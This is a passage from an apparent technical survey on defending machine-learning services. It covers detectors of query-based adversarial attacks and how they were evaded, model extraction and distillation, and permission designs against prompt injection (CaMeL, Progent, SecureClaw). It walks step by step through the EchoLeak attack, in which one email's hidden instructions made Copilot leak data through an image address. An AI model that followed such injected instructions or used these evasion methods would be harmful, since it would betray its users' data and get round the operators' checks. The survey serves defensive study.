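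Chen and colleagues tested the detector on small colour photographs with two label-only attacks. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. If every detection closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts for one picture. They then disguised the queries by transforming each picture before sending it. With the best disguise they found, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and still triggered 97 detections.

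The detector can only protect a particular picture. An attacker who will accept any mistake can submit ordinary photographs until the model gets one wrong. If the model is 92% accurate, this takes about 13 attempts, and the photographs don't need to resemble each other.

Accounts are a weak basis for the defence if an attacker can open them cheaply. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those of all customers, and refuses suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. It summarises a picture as follows:

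1. It rounds the colour values in steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A small photograph with 3,072 values has 3,053 such runs. For large photographs, each run has 50 values.
3. It computes a hash of each run, using a secret number that the attacker does not know.
4. It keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.

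Two pictures match if they share more than 25 of these hashes. Moving one colour value to a different step affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so most of the hashes usually stay the same. The attacker can't predict which runs will end up in the summary, because that depends on the secret number.

In the tests, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries. When the service refused all the queries that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues report that the older detector flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries. This is mostly because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears them after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51. The low rate matters only if the attacker can continue from a new account, as Li and colleagues assume.

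### Better attacks and newer detectors

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) presented OARS, a method that adapts an existing attack to the detector it faces. They tested it on four detectors, including the two above. Earlier attacks had almost never succeeded against the best of these, but OARS raised the success rate to almost 100% against all four on several sets of images.

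With OARS, the attacker uses each refusal or closed account to learn more about which queries the detector flags as too similar. Feng and colleagues also tried several changes to the detectors, but the attack's success rate stayed high.

Three newer detectors were meant to withstand OARS:

| Detector | What it compares |
|---|---|
| AdvQDet | Summaries from a network trained to give altered versions of one picture similar summaries, even when someone has altered them to evade detection |
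| QPA (Query Provenance Analysis) | Groups of related queries |
| GWAD (Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection) | The changes from each query to the next, because an attack's successive changes form a recognisable pattern |

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its detector caught more than 99% of attacks from seven methods within five queries. When the detector matches a query to an earlier one, the service can return the stored answer to the earlier query, which gives the attacker no new information about the model. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that two honest queries can resemble each other by chance, so its method, QPA, evaluates groups of queries.

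Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. An ordinary attack that could change each colour value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 out of 255, succeeded more than 99% of the time, and GWAD flagged under 1% of the queries. GWAD's developers had instead tested it with limits on the Euclidean norm of the change.

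The choice of measure also mattered for QPA. An ordinary attack against it succeeded 1.0% of the time under the Euclidean norm and 32.5% of the time under the other measure. QPA flagged about 98% of the queries in the second test. A detector can therefore flag nearly every query in an attack and still fail to prevent it, because a few unflagged queries are enough for some pictures.

AdvQDet was the strongest of the three. OARS never succeeded against it, and the ordinary attack fooled the model on only 4.5% of pictures, each time with its first query, when there was nothing to compare it with. Ali and colleagues then designed an attack for detectors of this kind and ran it on 200 large photographs. They restarted it repeatedly, as an attacker could do whenever a service clears its store, and raised the budget when progress slowed. The success rates are cumulative, so each row includes the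 pictures that had already fooled the model:

| Restarts so far | Budget | Success against AdvQDet | Success with random cropping added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 (13 out of 255) | 21.00% | 11.00% |
| 9 | 0.05 (13 out of 255) | 39.00% | 21.50% |
| 15 | 0.07 (18 out of 255) | 54.00% | 35.00% |
| 21 | 0.09 (23 out of 255) | 75.50% | 49.00% |

The last row represents 22 runs, counting the first. It probably overstates the danger to a service where people look at the pictures, since a budget of 23 is almost three times the usual 8. The attacker also received the model's scores. Even so, the result at 0.05 contradicts the claim that attacks on AdvQDet never succeed, because its developers used that budget.

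The last column shows the effect of input randomisation. The service crops each picture at random and enlarges the crop to the normal size, so the attacker cannot be sure whether his alteration or the crop changed the score. This reduced the final success rate by 26.5 percentage points, or about a third. A more intensive version of the attack, which included raising the number of queries from 700 to 5,000, increased success in a single run from 11% to 17%. Random cropping therefore seems worth adding, though it does not make the detector secure.

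*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) proposes a detector that uses the model's answers as well as the pictures, because the answers to an attacker's successive queries are related. An attacker may find it harder to disguise both.

### Memory, storage and false alarms

A detector can only compare a new query with those still in its store. If the service clears the store every night, an attacker can stop when a query is refused and resume the next day. Li and colleagues calculated that the fastest attack they tested would need 1,092 daily resets, or about three years, to succeed this way.

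That estimate applies to attacks not designed to evade the detector. QPA also clears its history every 24 hours, and its developers estimated that an attacker would need 333 days on average. Ali and colleagues fooled the model on 67.5% of pictures at a budget of 0.05 with only four restarts, which would take five days with a daily reset. After 14 restarts and two increases in the budget, they fooled it on 96%.

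Search time and privacy are stronger reasons than storage to clear the history. Each Blacklight summary has 50 hashes of 32 bytes, so a million of them take up 1.6 gigabytes. AdvQDet estimates 95 gigabytes for 100 million queries, which fits on an ordinary disk. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one large photograph directly with a million others, which is why detectors use summaries. Long histories also increase the risk to customers' privacy, although a summary reveals less than the original picture. All these methods require the service to read the queries, which it cannot do if they arrive under homomorphic encryption.

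A long history also causes more false alarms. Suppose that two unrelated pictures match by chance once in a billion comparisons. If the store contains n pictures, the chance that a new picture matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^n.

For a million stored pictures, this is about 0.1%. For 100 million, it is almost 10%.

Chen and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of honest queries. If the service closes an account after one alarm, a customer who sends 1,000 pictures has about a 63% chance of losing the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. A false alarm does much less harm if the service refuses only the single query, as Blacklight does.

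Pictures from honest customers can also be more alike than the ones in a test. Ali and colleagues tested how often AdvQDet matched a photograph of one traffic sign to a photograph of a different sign. With the stricter of two thresholds, this happened for 0.5% of stop signs but for almost 73% of signs with a speed limit of 80. If the service then returns the stored answer, it may give an honest customer the wrong speed limit. Cameras that send several frames of the same scene every second would probably cause similar problems.

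Despite these weaknesses, stateful detection can make an attack much more expensive. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to avoid every alarm and knows exactly when the next one would occur. If the service remembers each customer's last 10,000 queries, he can send 10,000 unrelated pictures before each expected alarm to displace his earlier queries. With 97 alarms to avoid, he needs about 970,000 queries. At Google's 2019 price, these would have cost roughly $1,500, compared with $20 for the attack without the detector. That may deter someone who wants to get one banned picture onto a website, but probably not a criminal who expects to earn much more from the attack.

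### Copying the model

Model extraction also relies on repeated queries, but the attacker wants to learn how the model behaves on many different inputs. OWASP says the number of queries grows with the variety of those inputs. Copying a simple model can take very few queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that attackers could copy several kinds of models from commercial services, including Amazon's and BigML's.

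Logistic regression, a common method for scoring loans, shows why this can be easy. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Anyone who knows p can reverse the last step, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that a model has two inputs and an attacker sends three queries:

| Inputs | Returned probability | Total z |
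|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.982 | 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.269 | −1 |

The first answer shows that the constant is 1. The second total is higher by 3, so the first weight is 3, and the third total is lower by 2, so the second weight is −2. The attacker now has the entire model. A model with 100 inputs would need 101 queries, which would take under two hours at one a minute.

Rounding the probabilities to two decimals changes the estimate of the first weight only from 3 to about 2.9. Returning only labels forces the attacker to search for the decision boundary, which takes many more queries. The 2016 paper found that harmful extraction was still possible with labels alone.

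Large language models have far too many parameters to copy this way, but an attacker may still recover part of one. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the final layer, but not the rest, of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. This layer turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because all the scores depend on that list, they follow a pattern from which an attacker can work out the list's length and, with enough queries, the layer itself. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack.

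Companies that want a competitor's abilities can instead use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic said that three other AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. One proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. The figures come from the company making the accusation, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

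If they are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges. A limit of one a minute would have delayed such an account by only 11 hours. Detectors that look for similar queries would also work poorly, because a developer collecting training data has good reason to ask varied questions. They work better against older extraction methods, some of which create each new query by slightly changing an earlier one. PRADA, an early detector for model extraction, checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, but Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can add dummy queries to make the distances fit.

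Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect distillation in its traffic and tightened checks on the kinds of accounts that the campaigns often abused. It also shares technical signs of such campaigns with other laboratories and cloud providers, and is working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Identifying linked accounts is probably more useful here than a stricter limit on each account, because an organisation that can open 24,000 accounts can replace the ones it loses.

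## Can permissions contain a model that has already been manipulated?

Permissions can prevent much of the damage from a manipulated model if software outside the model enforces them. A hostile email may get an assistant to try to send its owner's files to a stranger, but the attempt fails if the assistant cannot open the files or cannot send messages to strangers. Strict permissions also block some legitimate tasks, and they do not correct wrong answers.

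### The confused deputy

David C compared language models to the confused deputy, which was originally a compiler, a program that translates source code. It ran on a shared computer and could write to a folder that also held the billing records. A customer wasn't allowed to change those records, but he could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. When he named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, because the computer checked only the compiler's permission to write there and not the customer's.

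Security engineers call such standing rights ambient authority, because the program has them no matter who makes the request. The alternative is a capability, a reference to one particular file or service that includes the right to use it. If the customer had needed to give the compiler a capability for the output file, he could not have made it write to the billing file, because he had no capability for that file.

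The email assistant also has standing permission to search the mailbox, open documents and send messages, because its owner needs each of these at some point. Summarizing the day's messages requires only the mailbox search. But if one of those messages contains an instruction to send the latest contract to an outside address, the assistant's permissions allow it to comply.

This theft requires the assistant to read the hostile text, open the contract and send data out, all in the same task. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. Under least privilege, the assistant gets only the permissions its current task needs, so while writing the summary it could not open the contract or send data out.

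### Ways to narrow the assistant's rights

Permission-aware retrieval restricts what the model can read. Suppose a company's assistant searches 100,000 documents, and an employee may open only 2,000 of them. A careless design searches everything and relies on a prompt instruction not to reveal documents the employee may not see. An injection can override that instruction. A better design applies the employee's permissions during the search, so the other 98,000 documents never reach the model. The search index must also keep up with permission changes. If it copies permissions once a week, the assistant may quote a project's files to the employee for days after they have left the project.

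Tool permissions can depend on the task. For "reply to Anna", the software might allow one message, and only to Anna's address. Limiting the tool's arguments matters as much as limiting the tool, since permission to email anyone restricts very little.

The assistant's credentials can expire when the task ends, like the short-lived tokens described earlier. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual pieces of data. When the assistant fetches an invoice, a gateway keeps the invoice and gives the model a random reference number and a short summary. The reference works only for that user and session, for a limited time and for approved destinations. A manipulated model can pass the number to a stranger, but the stranger cannot use it to get the invoice. The summary can still leak, so it should contain no more than the model needs for planning.

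Before an irreversible action, such as a payment, the software can ask a person for approval. The approval has to cover the exact action, or a manipulated model could change the details afterwards. SecureClaw handles this as follows:

1. The model proposes an action, such as sending the invoice to a colleague.
2. The gateway adds the user and session, writes all the details in a fixed format and computes a hash of them with a secret key.
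3. A policy engine approves or denies the request with that hash. It may also require the user's confirmation.
4. A separate program, the only one that can send email, recomputes the hash. It sends the message only if the hash matches and the approval is recent and unused.

If the model changes the recipient after the third step, the hash no longer matches. But a user who has to approve every step will probably stop reading the details. Approval also doesn't recover all the performance lost to strict rules. In a test with simulated human approval, the restrictions in *Bounded Agents* (2026) still reduced task performance by 8.6 percentage points.

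All these rules need to be in code outside the model, not in the prompt. A program that checks the recipient of each message gives the same result whatever the model has read. *Bounded Agents* tests this kind of protection by assuming that the manipulation has already succeeded and inserting the attacker's tool call directly.

### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack. Copilot could read all the emails and files that its user could. It could not send email, so the attack used the answer on the user's screen instead:

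1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request. This gets its hidden instructions past Microsoft's injection filter.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. Its filter for outside links misses the address because of an unusual notation.
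4. The employee's program loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved addresses, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any page on request. This service passes the address, including the stolen details, to the attacker's server.

The Teams service was another confused deputy, because it used its approved status on behalf of an outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

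Copilot could access only what the victim could, which protected colleagues' private files but left everything the victim could read exposed. Limiting retrieval to the files needed to answer the question would have further limited how much data could leak. Removing the Teams service from the approved addresses would have blocked this route. Copilot never had permission to send email, so withholding that permission would have made no difference.

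A more general remedy would be a rule that the program loads nothing from outside while displaying an answer that draws on both internal documents and an outsider's email. Reddy and Gujral similarly recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents and basing access on where data came from. They acknowledge that an assistant restricted this way may miss relevant information.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

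Enforcing a rule about combinations requires a record of where each piece of data came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that keeps such a record. CaMeL builds on software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. One model plans from the user's request without seeing any untrusted data, which is read by a second model that has no tools.

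Suppose the assistant's owner asks it to send a guest list to the address in her caterer's latest email. The planning model writes a short program, such as this one:

```
email = latest_email(sender="caterer")
address = ask_reader("Where should the list go?", email)
guests = open_file("guest list")
send_email(to=address, attachment=guests)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the email to the reading model and stores the answer under the name "address". The planning model sees neither the email nor the answer. If the email contains an instruction to forward all her invoices, the interpreter doesn't forward them, because no line of the program tells it to.

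The email can still affect the program's data. It might trick the reading model into returning an attacker's address instead of the caterer's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a value computed from others takes its labels from them. In this example, the labels might be:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| email | The caterer | The owner and the caterer |
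| address | The email, through the reading model | The owner and the caterer |
| guests | The owner's files | The owner and her two co-organisers |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for outgoing mail might require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. It would block mail to the attacker's address, but also to the caterer's real address, since the owner never listed him as a reader of her file. She would have to add him or approve the message herself.

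Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's existing steps run. If the plan is to book another caterer when the first cancels, a forged cancellation can trigger that booking, but it cannot add a payment that the plan does not include.

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time. The policies cannot easily express a requirement for the whole task, such as that a security team's assistant must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. They may also deny a call after the assistant has done most of the work. CaMeLoT checks all the paths through a plan before running it. If it finds one that breaks a rule, it sends that path to the planning model, which can then write a new plan. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

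### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo or versions of it. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software, where attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. Ma and Schmid compared CaMeL with their own system, using the small model GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 97 |
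|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 68 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

The adapter that connected CaMeL to the test may have kept it from completing some tasks. But *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents another competing system, reports similar results. In its test, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, completed 31.0% of tasks and took 26.6 seconds per run. Both sets of results are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's.

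Some of the loss in completed tasks comes from CaMeL's policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of AgentDojo's banking tasks in which turning on these checks halved the number completed.

Separating the plan from the data can also prevent agents from completing tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without any policies on industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a file refers to a second file, an ordinary assistant can open that too, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allows for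 it. Stronger models seem better at anticipating such cases.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. The table shows the attack success rate for each model, again without policies:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
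| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Every attack on GPT-5.5 failed even without CaMeL, so this test cannot measure how much CaMeL would help it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because a large competition produced successful attacks against every leading model it included.

### Where CaMeL's tracking fails

The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the boundary between two agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this in a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants' details. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider. The coordinator handled the summary as untrusted data but included it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the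 whole request as trusted and added the extra email to its plan.

To fix this, the researchers gave each request separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version, and average completion of the maintenance tasks fell by only another 3.2 points.

The labels can also miss a secret that affects the program indirectly. Garby and colleagues describe a leak of this kind, which works roughly like this:

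```
small = True
rich = True
if balance > 100000: small = False
if small: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=stranger, text="rich")
```

If the balance is 150,000, the third line changes "small" to False and labels it secret. The interpreter then skips the fourth line, so "rich" stays True and keeps its original public label. The policy therefore allows the email, which reveals that the balance is above 100,000. If the balance is 50,000, "rich" becomes False and no email goes out.

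A stranger's email cannot make the planning model write these lines, because that model never reads it. The gap is more dangerous if hostile text gets into the user's own request. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose tracking covers such cases, with machine-checked proofs. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off.

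### Progent's rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls tool calls without separating the plan from the data, so developers can add it to an existing agent more easily. A language model writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task, and ordinary code blocks any call the list doesn't permit.

The list can change as the task proceeds. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. The software applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

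A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that can prove such statements about rules, checks this condition. Any other change needs approval.

Suppose a user tells the assistant to carry out the tasks in Alice's latest email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted in the user's chat account. The assistant now needs permission to read messages and post to the chat, so the software asks the user for approval. Once the assistant has looked up the account's name, the policy can, without further approval, limit posts to that account. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the assistant would need permission to send email, which the user can refuse.

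With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% when every policy expansion was approved automatically, and the assistant remained about as useful. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, few enough that a user might read them.

*Agent-Sentry* found a less favourable balance. On one set of tests, Progent blocked 88.4% of attacks and preserved 93.7% of the agent's usefulness. On another, it blocked 97.7% but preserved only 69.2%. One difficulty was that a contact called Lily appeared in both legitimate tasks and attacks. Including her on the list could let the attack succeed, but excluding her made the legitimate tasks fail. CaMeL's labels can sometimes resolve such a case because they show whether Lily's address came from the user or from a stranger's email.

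An organisation that cannot tolerate a single unauthorised payment may prefer CaMeL even though it completes fewer tasks. For an assistant that mostly drafts replies and books rooms, Progent is probably the better choice, since people may switch off a protection that makes more than half of their requests fail.

### Attacks that need no extra permission

An attacker may succeed without making the model do anything forbidden. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who manipulates a shopping agent into preferring his product among several suitable ones. The agent's task is to buy one of them, so no permission can forbid the purchase. They also exclude attacks that only change the agent's text. The recruiter's model described earlier needs no tools to recommend an unsuitable applicant. Similarly, an assistant with read-only access can repeat a false bank account number from a forged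 invoice, and the owner may then make the payment herself without the assistant exceeding its permissions.

CaMeL has the same weakness, because the reading model's answer can be wrong even when the plan is sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among the gaps in the design, along with side channels and trust in the user's first prompt. Because of that trust, if the owner pastes a supplier's report into her request, the planning model treats any instruction hidden in the report as her own.

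Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them accurate. CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output format, because the planning model writes code for data it hasn't seen. Every new tool therefore adds work, and an old policy may become wrong without anyone changing it. For example, if one of the owner's co-organisers leaves, he is still allowed to read the guest list until she removes him. Progent's automatic policies save some of this work, but in a second benchmark most of their failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell these apart without knowing which tools to trust.

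For the image classifier, permissions can only limit what happens after a wrong label. If the moderation model labels an altered violent picture harmless, the photo-sharing site publishes it as it would any harmless picture. The site could show uploads from new accounts to only a few people until a moderator has checked them. Fewer people would then see the picture before someone removed it, but honest newcomers would also have to wait to reach a wider audience.

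## Do the three layers strengthen or hinder one another?

The three layers support each other against attacks that break a rule, such as oversized files or requests without a valid key. Combining them adds no protection against an adversarial example from a paying customer, because it breaks no rule in any layer. Encryption can also hinder input validation, because a service cannot inspect the contents of a request it is unable to decrypt. The records that help an operator recognise attackers are also valuable enough to be a target for theft.

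### What each layer needs from the others

Rate limits depend on authentication. OWASP recommends a limit for each user, API key or session, and suggests using the IP address or a device fingerprint where a service can't reliably identify its users. An IP address is a poor substitute because a whole university may share one, so a strict limit would lock out most of its students. An attacker can also rent thousands of addresses to avoid the limit.

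Input validation depends on protection against tampering. If a gateway checks a loan application and forwards it unencrypted, someone on the internal network can change the amount after the check. A second TLS connection prevents this, but it does not help if the gateway and the scoring server read the same bytes differently. An application might contain the amount twice:

```
"loan_amount": 12000, "loan_amount": 900000
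```

When a request repeats a field name, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The gateway might therefore approve 12,000 while the server scores 900,000, even though nobody altered the request in transit. The loan service's rule against repeated field names prevents this. A more general remedy is for the gateway to forward its own parsed version of the request instead of the original bytes.

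Authentication and decryption need limits too, because both handle data from clients the service has not yet verified. The service has to read a login token before it can check the signature, so it should cap the token's length. Opening an encrypted connection can also require more computation from the server than from the client, which is a reason to limit unfinished connections.

### A sensible order of checks

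Cheap checks should come first, and strangers should reach as little code as possible. Checks on content should examine the same version of the input that the model will receive. For a service whose customers have accounts, this suggests the following order:

1. Limit the number of connections from each address, and close those that take too long to set up.
2. Complete the TLS handshake, which also identifies the client if the service uses mutual TLS.
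3. Cap the size of the request's headers and check the credential they contain.
4. Apply the customer's rate limit. Refused requests should count as well, or an attacker could test the later checks for free.
5. Read the body up to the maximum size. If the client signs its requests, check the signature now, before any parser handles the content.
6. Parse the body and apply the format rules, preferably in an isolated process with few permissions.
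7. Check the permissions that depend on the content, such as whether the customer's contract covers the model named in the request.
8. Run the learned filters and compare the query with earlier ones. These checks cost the most and need the resized picture or normalised text.
9. Run the model, and check permissions again at every tool call.

If an attacker sends 1,000 requests a second without a valid key, each with a 10-megabyte picture, a service that reads the pictures first has to take in 10 gigabytes a second. If it first checks the 2 kilobytes of headers in each request, it needs to process only 2 megabytes a second, though some of the picture data may already be on its way when it refuses.

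The repeated check in the last step matters because permissions can go out of date. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling component can therefore use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for every request.

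### Why the misses do not multiply

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Without independence, the second number has to be the share that the second layer misses among attacks that got past the first, and the third number the share that the third layer misses among those that got past both. An adversarial example that a registered customer sends over TLS passes every layer. For that attack, all three numbers are 1, so the layers together miss 100%.

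A test of each layer on its own would not reveal this. The table shows three invented collections of attacks:

| Attacks in the test | Each layer alone misses | Prediction if independent | All three together miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 that every layer stops, 100 that none stops | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 that only validation stops, 100 that only encryption stops, 100 that only access control stops | 66.7% | 29.6% | 0% |
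| The same 300, plus 100 that none stops | 75% | 42.2% | 25% |

In the first row, the prediction is 100 times too low. In the second, it is far too high because the layers cover each other's gaps. The third row is probably the closest to a real service. Validation stops malformed files from customers, encryption stops changes on the network, and access control stops unauthorized users, but adversarial examples from customers get past all three layers.

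Attackers who fail with the first 300 attacks can also switch to the kind that works, which raises the share that gets through towards 100%. An operator learns more by listing the kinds of attack and identifying which layer stops each one than by multiplying percentages.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, warns that attackers may also combine methods to penetrate layered defences more effectively. One failure can disable several layers at once. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The audit logs show these as normal actions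 by a trusted agent, so the failure of access control also delays detection.

### When the server cannot read the request

Under homomorphic encryption, the server cannot apply rules to the content of a request in the ordinary way. This hardly matters for some rules, such as those that block malformed image files, because the client has already converted the image to numbers and the server does not parse the file. The server can still check the size and format of the encrypted data.

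Range rules are a greater loss. The toy model from the section on encryption multiplied two inputs by the secret weights 3 and 4. With longer keys than in that example, a client could submit the inputs 1 and 1,000 and decrypt the result

3 × 1 + 4 × 1,000 = 4,003,

which reveals both weights at once if the client knows that they are small whole numbers. If the inputs could not exceed 5, the client might get 3 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 23, which also fits the weights 8 and 3. The missing rule makes the model easier to copy.

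The simplest solution is for the client's software to check the input before encrypting it. This catches honest mistakes, but a hostile client can remove the check or write their own software. The check works better when the operator controls the device, as a hospital does with its scanners.

A trusted execution environment lets the operator keep input validation on the server. *S3ML* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) runs model servers inside SGX enclaves and terminates TLS connections there too. A front end distributes the encrypted requests among the servers but cannot read them. In such a design, the front end can still limit the number and size of requests, but the parser and format rules have to run inside the enclave.

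Every parser and filter in the enclave adds code that clients must trust. The processors of the time reserved 128 megabytes of protected memory, of which programs could use about 93. When enclaves needed more, moving data in and out slowed programs about fivefold on average, according to earlier work that Ma and colleagues cite. Newer processors can protect far more memory, but an oversized picture still leaves less for other customers. The design also does not protect against side-channel or denial-of-service attacks, so size limits remain necessary.

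Attestation can conflict with attack detection. Ma and colleagues open the enclave's source code to users so that they can verify what runs there. If that code includes an attack detector, an attacker can study it too. A detector like Blacklight could still keep its secret number inside the enclave, but its method and thresholds would be public.

### Proving that a hidden input is valid

A client can also prove that its input obeys a rule without revealing the input. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. For a colour value between 0 and 255, it can work like this:

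1. The client writes the value as eight bits. For example, 108 becomes 01101100.
2. It sends a commitment to each bit, which works like a sealed envelope. The server cannot see the bit, and the client cannot change it.
3. For each bit b, the client proves that b × (b − 1) = 0. Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation.
4. The server combines the commitments to get a commitment to 128 times the first bit, plus 64 times the second, and so on. The hidden total cannot exceed 255.
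5. The client proves that its encrypted input contains the same value.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 8-bit colour values, so the client has to prove statements about 1,204,224 bits. Modern proof systems can combine these into one short proof that the server checks quickly, but the client still needs a lot of computation to produce it.

Such proofs are easier to use for small inputs. Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, collects statistics from many devices, each of which may contribute only a few numbers. Several servers jointly check that each contribution is valid, and none of them can read it as long as at least one server is honest. MUSE, the encrypted-inference protocol described earlier, checks that a client does not change its data partway through, but this does not establish that the client started with a permitted value.

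The server could avoid a separate proof by computing the check on the encrypted data. The verdict would be encrypted too, so the server could not read it, but it could multiply the model's score by the verdict. If c is 1 for a valid input and 0 for an invalid one, the client receives

c × f(x),

so an invalid input gets a score of zero. However, comparing numbers is one of the nonlinear operations that make encrypted computation slow.

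All these methods at best restore the rules that an ordinary service already has, so adversarial examples still pass.

### Private requests and the missing history

Some services try to hide both what a customer asks and who is asking. They can still require permission with blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a token without seeing it. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 33 and 3, and only the issuer knows the secret number 7. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33.

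1. A phone picks a token, 5, and a random number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends this to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks the customer's account and computes 7⁷, which leaves 28. It returns this number.
3. The phone divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, the signature for the token 5.
4. Later, the phone anonymously sends 5 and 14 to the inference service. The service computes 14³, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

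The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the service sees 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they cannot link the two pairs, because a different token and random number could also have produced the 7. For example, the token could have been 7 and the random number 1.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses single-use credentials based on blind signatures. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the device's IP address. The service can therefore confirm that a request comes from an authorised device without learning which one. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it, and only logs and measurements that Apple specified in advance may leave them.

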